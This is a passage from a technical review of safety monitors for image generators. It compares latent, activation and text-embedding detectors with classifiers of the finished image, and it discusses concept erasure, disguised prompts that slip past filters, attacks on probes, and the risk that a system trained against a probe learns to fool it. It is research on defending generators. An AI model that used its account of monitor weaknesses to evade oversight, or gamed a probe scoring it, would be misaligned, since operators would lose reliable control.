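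The comparison method, SAFREE, also projects embeddings but uses a hard threshold, so each word gets either the full edit or none. In the table, "made safe" is how often a vision-language model judged the new picture safe when a flagged prompt's original picture was unsafe. "Harmless altered" is how often the new picture no longer matched the request when the classifier had flagged a safe prompt whose original picture was also safe.

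| Generator | Made safe: SAGE | Made safe: SAFREE | Harmless altered: SAGE | Harmless altered: SAFREE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z-Image-Turbo | 67.0% | 49.2% | 1.6% | 4.8% |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 55.9% | 46.7% | 3.2% | 4.9% |
| HunyuanImage-2.1 | 29.9% | 21.4% | 7.5% | 8.6% |
| FLUX.2-klein-base-9B | 67.6% | 58.2% | 4.9% | 10.0% |
| InternVL-U | 54.1% | 29.2% | 1.2% | 2.6% |

These results suggest that the generators use information along the concept vectors. A comparison with random vectors would strengthen this evidence, because any change to the embedding alters the picture and may make some unsafe pictures safe by chance.

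About a third to 70% of the unsafe pictures remained unsafe, and *InGuard* does not test why. One possible reason is that the edit is often partial, since γ can be well below 1 and the settings also have to protect harmless requests. The list may also lack the direction the generator responds to. In the worked example, if the generator responds to blood along (1, 0) instead of along c, full projection reduces that signal only from 2 to 0.8. Such a mismatch is plausible because concept directions are fragmented in vision encoders, although the experiments that found this did not cover text encoders.

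Information about the concept may also remain elsewhere in the prompt. In a language model used as a text encoder, later vectors can contain information about earlier words. SAGE leaves the template markers around the user's text unchanged, so a marker after the text could still encode the concept. A description can also evoke a character without naming it. The classifier predicts only one protected character per prompt, so the projection may not remove a second character in the same scene.

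The text encoder alone can't explain how well SAGE works. Qwen-Image-2512 and HunyuanImage-2.1 share a main text encoder, yet SAGE made 55.9% of unsafe pictures safe in one and 29.9% in the other. The models differ in their denoisers and SAGE settings, and HunyuanImage-2.1 has a second text encoder.

Training a new probe on the edited embeddings could help narrow down the cause. If the probe still detected the risk in the prompts where the edit failed, the projection had left usable information behind. If it didn't, the harmful content more likely came from the denoiser's response to the rest of the scene.

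### Does a concept have a location?

Some captions make an image generator reproduce a picture from its training data. These memorised pictures allow a more precise test of whether content is stored in one place, because researchers can check for one particular image instead of a broad category like violence.

*Finding NeMo* (2024) searched for the neurons responsible for memorisation and switched them off. The search took 14.2 seconds per prompt on average. Switching off a small number of neurons was often enough to stop the generator from copying a whole training picture. Stopping it from copying a template, such as a layout that recurs with variations, often required switching off more. The method still worked for most prompts, but in a few cases the memorisation involved many neurons across several layers, and switching off a large number did not remove it.

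*Finding DoRI* (2025) challenged the idea that the picture is stored in such neurons. It found that *pruning*, which removes the neurons or weights that seem responsible, did not eliminate memorised pictures without harming the generator's general quality. Text embeddings that triggered the same picture were spread widely through the embedding space and could produce very different activations. Different pruning methods also selected different weights for the same picture.

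The two sets of results are compatible, because switching off a few neurons can stop a known caption from producing a picture while other inputs still produce it. The first experiment shows that those neurons matter for that caption, but they may not contain the picture. *Finding DoRI* had more success with adversarial fine-tuning, which searches for embeddings that bring the picture back and retrains the model so that they no longer do.

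If different inputs can produce the same picture through different activations, a probe that monitors activations and was trained on ordinary captions may miss some of those inputs. A check on the latent late in the run is less likely to miss them, because the picture's content has to appear there whichever activations produced it. However, the evidence comes from individual memorised pictures, and broad concepts such as nudity may behave differently.

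Erased concepts can often be recovered. Kim and Ghadiyaram tested a method that retrains a model's weights to remove nudity. The retrained model produced nudity in only 1.0% of images from I2P prompts, but in 90.8% of images from one collection of adversarial prompts, about the same as the original model (88.1%).

The measured recovery rate depends a lot on the test. For MACE, another erasure method, Kim and Ghadiyaram report 2.8% on a collection of prompts from one attack, while Tian and colleagues report 66.9% when using the same attack as a testing tool. The difference may be partly due to whether the attack searched for prompts that work on the erased model itself. A low rate on a fixed list of prompts is therefore weak evidence that a concept has been erased.

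A prompt doesn't change the weights, so if a prompt can recover an erased concept, the model could still draw it after erasure. The retraining had probably weakened the link between certain words and the concept. Cywiński and Deja describe this as masking a concept instead of removing it. Their own method holds up better against the attack they tried, but it leaves all the original weights in place, so the concept returns if someone removes the SAE. The method is acceptable for a company that runs the generator on its own servers, but it offers little protection once other people can download and modify the model.

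### Training against a probe

Researchers can also use a probe to provide the reward when they train a system to avoid harmful pictures. The system can then earn the reward either by making the picture safer or by finding unsafe pictures that the probe scores as safe.

Han and Lee used their safety probe, which reads the clean estimate, in this way. They left the generator's weights unchanged and trained a separate network with about 0.8 million parameters for Stable Diffusion 1.5. Every five steps, this network chooses a number a between 0 and 1, which controls how strongly to suppress unsafe content in the predicted noise:

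new prediction = guided prediction − 3 · a · d.

To compute d, the program finds how much the user's prompt and a prompt for unsafe content each change every number in the noise prediction. If both changes have the same sign and the unsafe one is large enough, d is the smaller change. Otherwise, d is zero. For example, if the user's prompt raises a number by 0.3 and the unsafe prompt raises it by 0.2, d is 0.2. With a = 0.5, the program subtracts 3 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.3. If the user's prompt had lowered the number, d would be zero and the program would subtract nothing.

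The network receives a reward whenever the probe's score drops from one control point to the next, and penalties for strong interventions and for moving the latent far from its original path. At the end of the run, it is also rewarded for visual quality and for matching the prompt, and penalised for any unsafe content that the two image classifiers used to train the probe detect in the finished picture.

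On the ordinary test prompts, the share of inappropriate pictures fell from 41% to 21%, the same as with SAFREE. On adversarial prompts it fell from 49% to 17%, compared with 20% for SAFREE. FID rose from 14.43 to 15.76.

The probe became slightly less accurate on the pictures that the trained network steered. Its AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.94, and the share of unsafe cases it missed rose from 4% to 6%. Neither figure measures errors that the probe shares with the two classifiers.

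Han and Lee therefore repeated the evaluation with Q16, an image classifier that was not used in the training. The share of images Q16 classified as inappropriate fell from 43% to 20% on ordinary prompts and from 51% to 18% on adversarial ones. So the improvement was not specific to the classifiers used in the reward, although Q16 also makes mistakes.

One version was trained without the final reward, so its only safety signal came from the probe. The two image classifiers flagged just 22% of its pictures from ordinary prompts as inappropriate, compared with 19% for the full method in the same test. If the network had learned mainly to fool the probe, the classifiers would have flagged many more pictures.

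The network had little opportunity to do so because it outputs only nine numbers per picture, each controlling how much of a fixed kind of correction to apply. When Han and Lee ran attacks that could alter the latent directly, the probe's miss rate rose to 13% for an attack aimed at the probe and 17% for one aimed at the whole control system. Training all of a generator's weights against the probe would also give an optimiser far more freedom, but Han and Lee did not test that. A developer who trains a generator this way should keep at least one detector out of the reward and check its results against human judgments during training.

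## Internal monitors compared with classifiers of the finished image

Intervention experiments show that generators use some of the concepts that researchers find in their activations. Few studies have tested whether a monitor that reads those activations makes fewer mistakes than a classifier that examines the finished image. In the test that came closest to a fair comparison, an internal detector was slightly less accurate than an image classifier on all five generators, but it could stop harmful runs about halfway through.

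Most studies of internal monitors leave image classifiers out, including those of In-Generation Detection by Yang and colleagues and CSTI by Li and colleagues.

### Reading the denoiser with its own attention weights

Wukong, which Liu and colleagues built for Stable Diffusion, takes activations as input but is trained on labels of the finished image. SDXL completes nine of 50 denoising steps and most of the tenth, up to the last cross-attention layer, before Wukong makes its prediction.

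In that layer, two weight matrices produce the queries and keys used to score how well each position in the latent matches each word of the prompt. Wukong reuses both matrices but replaces the prompt with seven words, one for each category of harm, such as "sexual" and "violence". The score for "sexual" is roughly what the generator would have computed if the prompt had contained that word.

The softmax then runs over positions instead of words, so each category's weights add up to one across the picture. Suppose four positions have scores of 3, 0, 0 and 0 for "sexual". The softmax gives the first position a weight of 0.87 and the others 0.04 each. If a feature has the value 1 at the first position and 0 elsewhere, its weighted average is 0.87, while a plain average would be 0.25. The attention weights therefore keep the signal from a small harmful region from being averaged out by a harmless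 background. A small network turns the weighted averages into seven probabilities, and Wukong stops the run if any exceeds 0.5.

To train and test it, Liu and colleagues made Wukong-Demons, a collection of 7,640 prompts with ten seeds each. GPT-4o-mini, a vision-language model, labelled the pictures. The table gives AUROC on this collection and two others.

| Test set | Unsafe pictures from its prompts | Wukong | Best text filter | Wukong with a plain average |
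|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wukong-Demons | 54% | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| I2P | 32% | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| CoPro | 21% | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

The drop in the last column suggests that the generator's own matching of words to positions helps the monitor. However, a plain average also removes the separate view of the picture for each category, which may cause some of the drop.

Wukong's advantage over text filters is harder to interpret. Ninety percent of the Wukong-Demons prompts produced an unsafe picture from at least one seed, but only 54% of the pictures were unsafe, so a filter that sees only the prompt must misclassify some of them. But Wukong also trained on this collection, while the best text filter, OpenAI's moderation model, was used without further training. Liu and colleagues added COCO captions as safe examples in both training and testing, so differences in writing style may also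 have helped Wukong. A probe on the text embedding, trained on the same picture labels, would show how much the denoiser's activations add.

Liu and colleagues describe Wukong's accuracy as comparable to that of image filters, but they report no accuracy figures for any image filter. They say they skipped this comparison because their aim was efficiency, and they acknowledge that image filters are typically highly accurate. Their evidence on speed is better. A check at step 10 is complete about 1.9 seconds into the run, while the times they measured for each part of the process add up to 7.9 seconds for a finished image. Wukong therefore produces a result at least four times sooner than any classifier of the finished image could.

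### Image classifiers tested on unfinished pictures

Yang and colleagues did include image classifiers in their tests of FLOWGUARD, their preview reader, but they gave those classifiers unfinished pictures.

FLOWGUARD first converts the latent z into a small picture, Wz + b. For each generator, the researchers choose W and b to make this picture as close as possible to the real decoder's output. The smallest converter has only 12 parameters and makes each of three colours a weighted sum of four latent channels. A converter fitted on as few as 100 pairs of latents and pictures gives recognisable previews of 128 by 128 pixels. A filter then removes fine detail, which at early steps is mostly noise, and a vision transformer classifies what remains.

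The transformer was trained in four stages, starting with previews from steps 30 to 49 of a 50-step run and ending with previews from steps 20 to 30. The training also penalised changes in its output between steps of the same run. A vision-language model labelled the training set and people labelled the test set, both using the finished images.

At step 20, on the five generators used in training, FLOWGUARD's F1 was between 0.86 and 0.90. Falconsai, an ordinary image classifier for unsafe content, scored between 0.66 and 0.71. But Falconsai flagged every preview, which gives an F1 of 0.67 when half the pictures are harmful. The improvement of more than 30% in F1 that the paper emphasizes is therefore roughly an improvement over flagging everything. LlavaGuard, a vision-language model trained for safety, caught none of the harmful pictures from two of the five generators.

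Yang and colleagues had not retrained these classifiers on noisy previews, and one of their own experiments shows that this matters. They trained a version of FLOWGUARD at a fixed noise level, without the four stages. Its F1 peaked at 0.78 around steps 20 to 25, then fell to 0.67 by step 49, where the picture is clearest. A classifier trained only on noisy pictures can fail on clean ones, and the reverse happened with Falconsai, which was made for clean pictures.

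The F1 score of the full version of FLOWGUARD rose steadily as the noise cleared, from 0.75 at the earliest steps tested to 0.95 at the end. This is better evidence on the central question than the comparison with Falconsai, because the detector stays the same and only the image changes. An operator who cared only about accuracy would therefore wait for the finished image.

The linear conversion makes it quick to inspect an image before generation finishes. Yang and colleagues report that the conversion takes 0.2 seconds, compared with 8.1 seconds for the full decoder. The time saved depends heavily on the hardware and software, though, since Liu and colleagues measured full decoding in SDXL at only 0.46 seconds.

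### The same network on latents and on finished pictures

*InGuard*, a paper from a team at Alibaba, makes the fairest comparison. It trains two versions of the same network, ConvNeXt-Base. One classifies the finished image, and the other classifies the one-step clean estimate of the latent. Only the first layer of the second version is changed, so that it accepts latent channels. Both versions learned to detect pornography, gore and five protected characters from the same pool of up to 50,000 examples.

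The test used 10,000 prompts. A vision-language model wrote them to reproduce real images, and a language model inserted the characters into some of the prompts. Another vision-language model, Qwen3.7-Plus, labelled the generated pictures. The table gives the results after training on the full pool, with F1 as a percentage averaged over the three kinds of risk.

| Generator | Steps completed at the check | Latent detector's F1 below image detector's | Harmless requests flagged: image | Harmless requests flagged: latent |
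|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z-Image-Turbo | 4 of 9 | 0.26 points | 8.77% | 9.40% |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 5 of 10 | 0.83 points | 6.86% | 7.15% |
| HunyuanImage-2.1 | 5 of 10 | 0.90 points | 3.98% | 5.47% |
| FLUX.2-klein-base-9B | 5 of 10 | 0.38 points | 5.71% | 6.70% |
| InternVL-U | 9 of 20 | 1.71 points | 7.30% | 7.82% |

The latent detector did slightly worse on every generator by both measures, but when it stops a run, it avoids 50% to 55.6% of the denoising steps. That would be a reasonable trade for many services.

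The comparison does not match the two detectors' false-positive rates, since each detector outputs whichever class scores highest. Detectors with similar F1 scores can have very different false-positive rates. On Z-Image-Turbo, the latent detector ConvNeXt-Tiny had almost the same F1 as the larger ConvNeXt-Base (92.66 and 92.87). ConvNeXt-Tiny flagged 6.2% of harmless requests and caught 92.5% of harmful ones, while ConvNeXt-Base flagged 9.4% and caught 95.6%. An operator can therefore infer little from an F1 gap of less than one point about how the detectors would compare at a false-positive rate of, say, 1%.

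This detector reads a preview of the image, not the model's activations, so its results can't show whether concept directions or learned features would help a monitor. Wukong reads activations but isn't compared with image classifiers.

### Why latents are harder to classify

If a latent contains everything needed to draw the picture, a classifier should in principle be able to find the same harm in the latent as in the finished image. In *The Learnability Gap in Medical Latent Diffusion*, Dombrowski, Nützel and Kainz (2026) tested why this is difficult in practice. They encoded real medical images as latents, decoded them again, and trained classifiers on the originals, the latents and the decoded copies. Classifiers did about as well on the copies as on the originals, so the latents had kept the relevant information. But classifiers trained directly on the latents did much worse, losing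 more than 18 points of balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the classes) on skin lesions and 6 to 13 points on chest X-rays.

The image classifier used ResNet-50 and the latent classifiers used ConvNeXt-Tiny. Tuning the latent classifiers and training them to imitate an image classifier narrowed the gap but did not close it. Dombrowski and colleagues suspect that the encoder spreads fine texture over patterns that convolutional networks have difficulty detecting. The decoder can undo those patterns because it and the encoder were trained together.

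*InGuard* gives some support for this explanation. Before safety training, the Alibaba team taught the latent detector to imitate a network that saw the same photographs as ordinary pictures. The table shows F1 on Z-Image-Turbo with and without this step.

| Labelled examples | Latent, no imitation | Latent, with imitation | Finished picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 86.63 | 90.18 | 91.01 |
| 50,000 | 92.05 | 92.87 | 93.13 |

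More labels and better preparation closed most of the original gap, which means much of it came from the difficulty of learning and not from missing information. The gap in medicine may be much larger because telling one skin lesion from another depends on fine texture, while a cartoon character or a naked body is recognisable from its outline.

Latents also have an advantage when computing time is limited. Dombrowski and colleagues trained classifiers for 24 hours on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. The latent classifier reached a balanced accuracy of 63.0%, compared with 45.9% for one that had to decode each latent first, because it processed 3,200 examples per second instead of 50.

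### What accounts for InGuard's fewer false alarms

The Alibaba team also compared two complete safety systems. The *outer guardrail* checks the prompt with a separate text classifier and the finished image with the ConvNeXt-Base image detector. InGuard checks the prompt through the generator's own text encoder, edits the embeddings of risky prompts with SAGE, and then runs the latent detector.

A blocked request counts as safe in the safety rate. A request counts as disturbed if the prompt and the original picture were both harmless, but the system blocked the request or changed the picture so that it no longer matched the prompt.

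| Generator | Safety rate: outer | Safety rate: InGuard | Disturbed: outer | Disturbed: InGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z-Image-Turbo | 98.18% | 98.23% | 9.93% | 2.63% |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 98.76% | 98.78% | 10.63% | 4.52% |
| HunyuanImage-2.1 | 97.90% | 97.90% | 9.33% | 3.51% |
| FLUX.2-klein-base-9B | 97.02% | 98.59% | 10.05% | 2.81% |
| InternVL-U | 97.86% | 98.15% | 9.45% | 3.14% |

InGuard was at least as safe as the other system and interfered with less than half as many harmless requests. The latent detector is unlikely to be the reason, because on its own it flagged more harmless requests than the image detector did. The two systems also differ in at least three other ways.

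InGuard's prompt classifier averages the vectors from the text encoder and passes the result to a small network, which grades pornography and gore from 0 to 5 and identifies protected characters. It graded pornography correctly for 93.0% to 93.8% of prompts, compared with 90.7% for the outer guardrail's classifier. It also raised false alarms on fewer harmless prompts, 3.8% to 6.6% compared with 8.0%.

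That improvement may simply come from using a bigger language model. The outer classifier relies on an encoder with 278 million parameters, while four of the five generators have text encoders with roughly four to eight billion. These encoders are general language or vision-language models, so their ability to recognize pornographic content need not come from being trained to generate images. Reusing them still keeps the system small, because InGuard adds only about 100 million parameters, compared with 371 million for the outer guardrail.

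The second difference is the threshold for blocking a prompt. The outer guardrail blocks any prompt graded 3 or higher for pornography, or 2 or higher for gore. InGuard blocks pornography only at grade 5, and gore at grade 2, 4 or 5, depending on the generator. If both classifiers wrongly graded a swimwear advertisement 3 for pornography, the outer guardrail would block it and InGuard would let it through.

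The third is that InGuard edits the embeddings of prompts in between instead of refusing them. An edited request counts as disturbed only if the new picture no longer fits the prompt or the detector blocks it. The outer guardrail cannot edit embeddings, but it could have disturbed fewer requests with the same two classifiers by refusing fewer prompts and relying more on the image detector.

Comparing whole systems can't separate these effects. A simple test would isolate the latent detector's effect by keeping InGuard's prompt classifier and SAGE but replacing the latent detector with the image detector, set to the same false-positive rate.

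The disturbance figures also leave out many requests. On Z-Image-Turbo, InGuard's prompt classifier flagged 39% of the requests whose original pictures were safe, about 2,000 of the test's 10,000 requests. Most of these had prompts labelled risky, so they don't count toward disturbance even if InGuard blocked them or altered their pictures. The outer text classifier flagged almost the same share, so the internal prompt classifier had almost no advantage in false alarms on this generator when judged by the pictures instead of the prompts.

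This exclusion may also explain why the latent detector alone flagged 9.40% of harmless requests on Z-Image-Turbo, while the full system containing it disturbed only 2.63%. The two rates almost certainly refer to different sets of requests, perhaps because the detector's rate includes risky prompts that happened to produce safe images.

### When the finished picture decides the label

Liu and colleagues, Yang and colleagues and the Alibaba team all judged whether a run was harmful by looking at the finished image. An image classifier that applied the same definition of harm perfectly would make no mistakes, so no internal monitor could be more accurate, even in a perfectly matched experiment.

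The same holds when the labels are uncertain. Suppose that annotators disagree about a picture and 70% of them call it unsafe. If they see only the picture, their votes don't depend on the activations that produced it, so

P(unsafe | picture, activations) = P(unsafe | picture) = 0.7.

Once a monitor has made full use of the picture, the activations can't improve its prediction.

Some samplers add no new noise during a run, so the prompt, the settings and the latent at any step together determine the finished image. With these samplers, an ideal internal monitor could at least match the accuracy of an image classifier. *Towards Understanding Unsafe Video Generation* (2024) bases a defence for video generators on this determinism, training a separate detector for each denoising step and combining their scores. But a detector at step 10 would have to predict the result of the remaining steps,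 which the generator itself needs a large network to compute, while an image classifier receives that result as input.

Image classifiers make mistakes, and an internal monitor could outperform a weak one. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) compared three classifiers with human labels on 400 generated pictures. Stable Diffusion's safety checker agreed with the human label on 59.0% of the pictures, a classifier called Unsafe Diffusion on 73.5%, and Moderation API on 89.2%. The two human annotators also disagreed on some pictures. Their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.786, where 1 is perfect. Outperforming Stable Diffusion's checker is therefore only weak evidence that a monitor works well, and a comparison with a strong, recently trained image classifier would be more informative.

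When a model supplies the labels, its mistakes become part of the definition of harm. In one example from Wukong-Demons, the same suggestive prompt produced pictures of hands from two different seeds. GPT-4o-mini labelled one picture harmless and the other sexual, because the hands suggested intimacy. Many people would call both harmless, but a monitor that did so would be marked wrong on one of them. Han and Lee trained their probe on the scores of two image classifiers, so it has the same limitation.

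In *InGuard*, a manual audit of about 1,000 images found the labels more than 98% accurate, but the possible error of up to 2% is larger than any of the F1 gaps between the image and latent detectors. The labelling rules also treat blurred or partly hidden content as harmless, so if an internal monitor detected a blurred nude from the generator's activations, the test would count that as a false alarm.

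An internal monitor is more likely to outperform a classifier of the finished image when harm depends on something the image doesn't show. For example, a policy might forbid drawing a protected character on request but allow an accidental resemblance. Two almost identical pictures of a blue robot cat would then need different labels, and the prompt or the activations could help tell them apart. To test this, researchers would need to label images based on the request or on how the image came about, and to compare the monitor with a prompt filter.

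### Rare harm and small savings

About half of the pictures in Wukong-Demons and the *InGuard* test are harmful. The share is likely to be far lower on a public service, so with the same detection and false-positive rates, a larger proportion of the flagged pictures would be harmless.

Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and a monitor catches 95% of harmful requests with a false-positive rate of 5%. Out of a million requests, 1,000 are harmful and the monitor flags 950 of them. It also flags 5% of the 999,000 harmless ones, which is 49,950. The share of flags that are correct is

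950 / (950 + 49,950) = 1.9%.

More than 50 harmless requests are flagged for every harmful one. The false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for half the flags to be correct with 95% of harmful requests still caught. None of these studies reports how its internal monitor performs at such a low rate.

The saving in compute is also smaller than it first appears. If a monitor stops 1% of requests halfway through, the average cost per request is

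0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.995

of a full run, a saving of 0.5%. The monitor in the previous example would save more, about 2.5%, because it stops about 5% of all runs. But nearly all of that saving would come from refusing harmless requests.

The monitor itself also takes time on every request. Wukong's classifier takes 0.124 seconds and saves about six seconds when it stops a run, so it has to stop about 2% of requests to make up for the time it adds. An image classifier also takes time to run, so an internal monitor that replaces one can stop fewer requests and still make up for its own time. The Alibaba team caution that their figure of 50% to 55.6% counts only denoising steps in stopped runs and does not measure the average cost of serving requests.

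Saving compute is therefore a weak reason to install an internal monitor unless a service receives many harmful requests, for example during an attack. The monitor may still be worthwhile because users get a refusal sooner and the run stops before it produces a harmful picture.

### Using both monitors

An operator doesn't have to choose between an internal monitor and an image classifier. Suppose both catch 95% of harmful requests with a false-positive rate of 5%, and their mistakes are independent. For a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful, the possible rules give these results:

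| Rule | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked | Correct share of blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor alone | 950 | 49,950 | 1.9% |
| Block if either flags | 998 | 97,403 | 1.0% |
| Block only if both flag | 903 | 2,498 | 26.5% |

Requiring both the internal monitor and the image classifier to flag a request before blocking it removes 95% of the false alarms and misses only 47 more harmful requests. Real monitors would do less well, because both process versions of the same picture and may both flag a marble statue as a naked person. If the image classifier repeated half of the internal monitor's false alarms, 24,975 harmless requests would still be blocked and only 3.5% of blocks would be correct. Pairing an image classifier with a monitor that reads the text embedding might work better, since the two are less likely to make the same errors.

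This rule also loses the compute savings, because the generator has to finish a flagged image before the image classifier can check it. A compromise is to have the internal monitor stop a run immediately only when its score passes a very high threshold, and have the image classifier check every finished image. That would stop the most obvious cases early, leave the uncertain ones to the more accurate classifier, and catch harmful details that appear only in later steps.

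Neither Liu and colleagues nor the Alibaba team tested an internal monitor followed by an image classifier. Such a test would need to measure how often the two make the same mistakes and include many more harmless requests than harmful ones. With 1,000 harmless requests, a false-positive rate of 0.1% is one false alarm, which is too few to set a threshold reliably.

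## Tests on look-alike, disguised and unfamiliar cases

Most of the tests so far compare openly harmful requests with ordinary photo captions. Real users also ask for stage blood and boxing matches, and some reword a forbidden request to get it past a filter. Operators also change generators. Several papers have tested monitors on these cases, where the easy cues are missing.

### Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones

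*OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) collected 4,600 harmless prompts that sound risky, such as a request for a tutorial on destroying infrastructure with fireworks in Minecraft. The prompts cover nine categories, including sexual content, violence, copyright and privacy. For seven of the categories, the language model Gemini 2.0 Flash turned harmless questions that chatbots tend to refuse into image prompts. It wrote the violence and discrimination prompts from scratch because the existing questions were too mild or too silly. Gemini then removed prompts it classified as harmful, and human reviewers who checked samples of the rest found more than 92% harmless in each category. The researchers then gave each prompt to another model eight times and kept only those it refused often enough.

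Li and colleagues tested their monitor, CSTI, and six others on a 1,800-prompt version. They adapted every trainable monitor on 200 of the prompts and measured false alarms on the other 1,600.

| Monitor | Reads | False alarms, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | False alarms, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSTI | Denoiser | 5.3% | 8.3% |
| DAG | Denoiser | 7.8% | 8.1% |
| In-Generation Detection (IGD) | Denoiser | 15.8% | 16.2% |
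| Latent Guard | Text embedding | 16.4% | 14.2% |
| Wukong | Denoiser | 20.4% | 18.2% |
| GuardT2I | Text embedding | 32.5% | 26.1% |
| Text classifier | Prompt | 38.4% | 38.4% |

DAG looks for harmful concepts in the cross-attention maps, and GuardT2I turns the text embedding back into ordinary language and checks the result. All the monitors that read internal values raised fewer false alarms than the text classifier. But Latent Guard, which doesn't read the denoiser, did about as well as IGD and better than Wukong, so access to the forming picture can't fully explain the difference.

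CSTI's low rates may not carry over to a real service. The 200 adaptation prompts came from the same source as the test prompts, so the monitor may have learned to recognise how OVERT prompts are written, and a service's own users would write differently.

A monitor can also lower its false alarms by flagging fewer prompts. DAG had few false alarms here, but in the main comparison on Stable Diffusion 1.4 it caught only 49% of unsafe prompts. Li and colleagues don't report how many harmful prompts the adapted monitors still caught. OVERT includes 1,785 harmful rewrites of its harmless prompts, which would be well suited to measuring this.

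The third reservation is that CSTI's detectors look for nudity or violence, while most OVERT categories concern other subjects, such as copyright. Harmless prompts about those subjects are unlikely to set off the detectors. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, CSTI raised about 84 false alarms in 1,600 prompts, or 5.3%. If the categories are equally represented, about 356 of those prompts concern sex or violence. In the worst case, all the false alarms came from these prompts, which would make their false-alarm rate 24%. Without a breakdown by category, the true rate for these prompts could be well above 5.3%.

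A classifier that checks the finished picture has an advantage on such prompts, because the picture shows a video game and not a real explosion. Cheng and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large with an image checker refused almost none of the harmless prompts. The advantage is probably smaller than this suggests, since the checker looks mainly for sexual content and would also let through most images that are harmful in other ways. Across the systems and categories they tested, higher refusal rates on harmless prompts tended to go with safer responses to harmful ones (rank correlation 0.90).

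Some of the alarms counted as false may be correct. The prompts were supposed to be harmless, but three vision-language models, by majority vote, classified 4.5% of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large's pictures as harmful in the category of individual privacy.

*InGuard* includes a different kind of look-alike, with harmless prompts that ask for characters from the same series as a protected one, for other copyrighted characters, or for things like "a round blue robot animal without ears". Its false-alarm rates combine these with all other harmless prompts, so we can't tell how often its detectors mistake a look-alike for the protected character.

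### Disguised prompts

Disguised prompts are requests for harmful pictures, worded in ways that text filters miss. Liu and colleagues tested Wukong on 1,000 such prompts from a published collection and on two sets of 200 made with other methods, and labelled each prompt by the picture it produced. Wukong's AUROC was 0.83 on the published collection and 0.88 and 0.92 on the two smaller sets. The best text filter, OpenAI's moderation model, scored between 0.58 and 0.65.

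Some of the text filters' scores are too low to take at face value. A list of forbidden words scored 0.18 to 0.33. For a filter that only answers yes or no,

AUROC = (1 + true-positive rate − false-positive rate) / 2,

so a word list that never matches anything scores 0.5. A score of 0.18 would require its false-positive rate to exceed its true-positive rate by more than 60 percentage points. Liu and colleagues explain the low scores by the absence of forbidden words, but that would account for a score near 0.5, not one far below it. Wukong's own scores are better evidence than the size of its lead.

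Li and colleagues also tested monitors on disguised prompts, with thresholds set to flag 5% of harmless prompts. CSTI did worst on prompts from the same source as Liu and colleagues' set of 1,000. The table gives the share of these prompts that each of four monitors detected.

| Generator | CSTI | Wukong | IGD | Latent Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 95.6% | 84.7% | 93.8% | 56.4% |
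| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 90.3% | 77.9% | 87.9% | 56.3% |
| SDXL | 92.2% | 81.9% | 72.6% | 64.9% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 78.4% | 70.5% | 59.3% | 66.3% |
| Z-Image | 92.9% | 96.3% | 36.9% | 60.5% |

CSTI and Wukong did better than Latent Guard on every generator, though neither was trained on disguised prompts. IGD's detection rate fell from 94% on the oldest generator to 37% on Z-Image, and it was lower than Latent Guard's on the last two generators. Reading the denoiser therefore doesn't guarantee that a detector will withstand disguised wording.

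These percentages don't measure how many harmful pictures the monitors stopped, because Li and colleagues count every prompt in the collection as unsafe, even if it produces a harmless picture. Many of these prompts no longer work. The *InGuard* team ran prompts from the same source on five current generators and got pornographic pictures from 1% to 26% of them, depending on the generator, with 11% on Z-Image-Turbo, a faster relative of Z-Image. Most of the prompts that a monitor catches on a recent generator may therefore be ones that wouldn't have produced a harmful picture. It is also unclear how many of the 22% that CSTI missed on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium produced one.

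Neither comparison includes an image classifier, which checks the finished picture. If a disguised prompt succeeds, the picture contains the harmful content, and an image classifier could detect it however the user worded the request. These results are a reason to prefer internal monitors to text filters, but not to image classifiers.

### Opponents who adapt to the monitor

The people who devised these disguises were trying to get past older safeguards, such as text filters, so they had no reason to avoid setting off Wukong or CSTI. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Li and colleagues report a test with prompts optimised against their own monitor. Yang and colleagues report no test of FLOWGUARD on disguised prompts, and *InGuard* leaves resistance to deliberate rewording for future work.

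Han and Lee's attack on their own safety probe comes closest to such a test, but it changed the latent directly, which users of a hosted service can't do. It therefore doesn't show how hard it would be to mislead a probe with words alone.

The published detection rates therefore apply only to people who are not trying to fool the monitor, and they probably overstate how often it would catch people who are. Similarly, a model that has had a concept erased may pass tests on a fixed list of prompts but still produce the concept when someone searches for prompts that elicit it.

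Even an opponent who knows nothing about the monitor can keep trying. If a monitor catches 95% of attempts and its misses are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts gets through is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%.

A monitor that catches one version of a request will probably catch similar ones, so in practice its misses are not independent. But its detection rate on single prompts is still a poor measure of how well it stops a user who keeps trying, and the same is true of output classifiers. Operators can respond by counting blocked requests per account.

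A better test would let hired testers see the monitor's decisions, give them a fixed number of attempts, and have people judge the pictures that got through. Repeating the test on an image classifier, with the same testers and limit, would show which of the two is harder to get past.

### Unfamiliar generators

Most internal monitors need new training for each generator. CSTI needs only a few hundred prompts, but *InGuard*'s latent detector needs far more data. Generating one training example took 5 to 28 seconds on a single Nvidia H20 processor, so the full set of 50,000 would take about 3 to 16 days at that rate.

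Yang and colleagues designed FLOWGUARD to avoid this. They trained its classifier on previews from five generators and tested it on four others. For each new generator, they fitted only the linear formula that turns latents into small pictures, and this fitting requires no safety labels. The table shows the results at step 20 of 50. The last column is calculated from other figures in the paper and does not appear there.

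| Generator | True-positive rate | Precision | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five used in training | 0.88–0.94 | 0.83–0.92 | 0.08–0.21 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.28 |
| Z-Image | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.08 |
| SDXL | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.16 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.08 |

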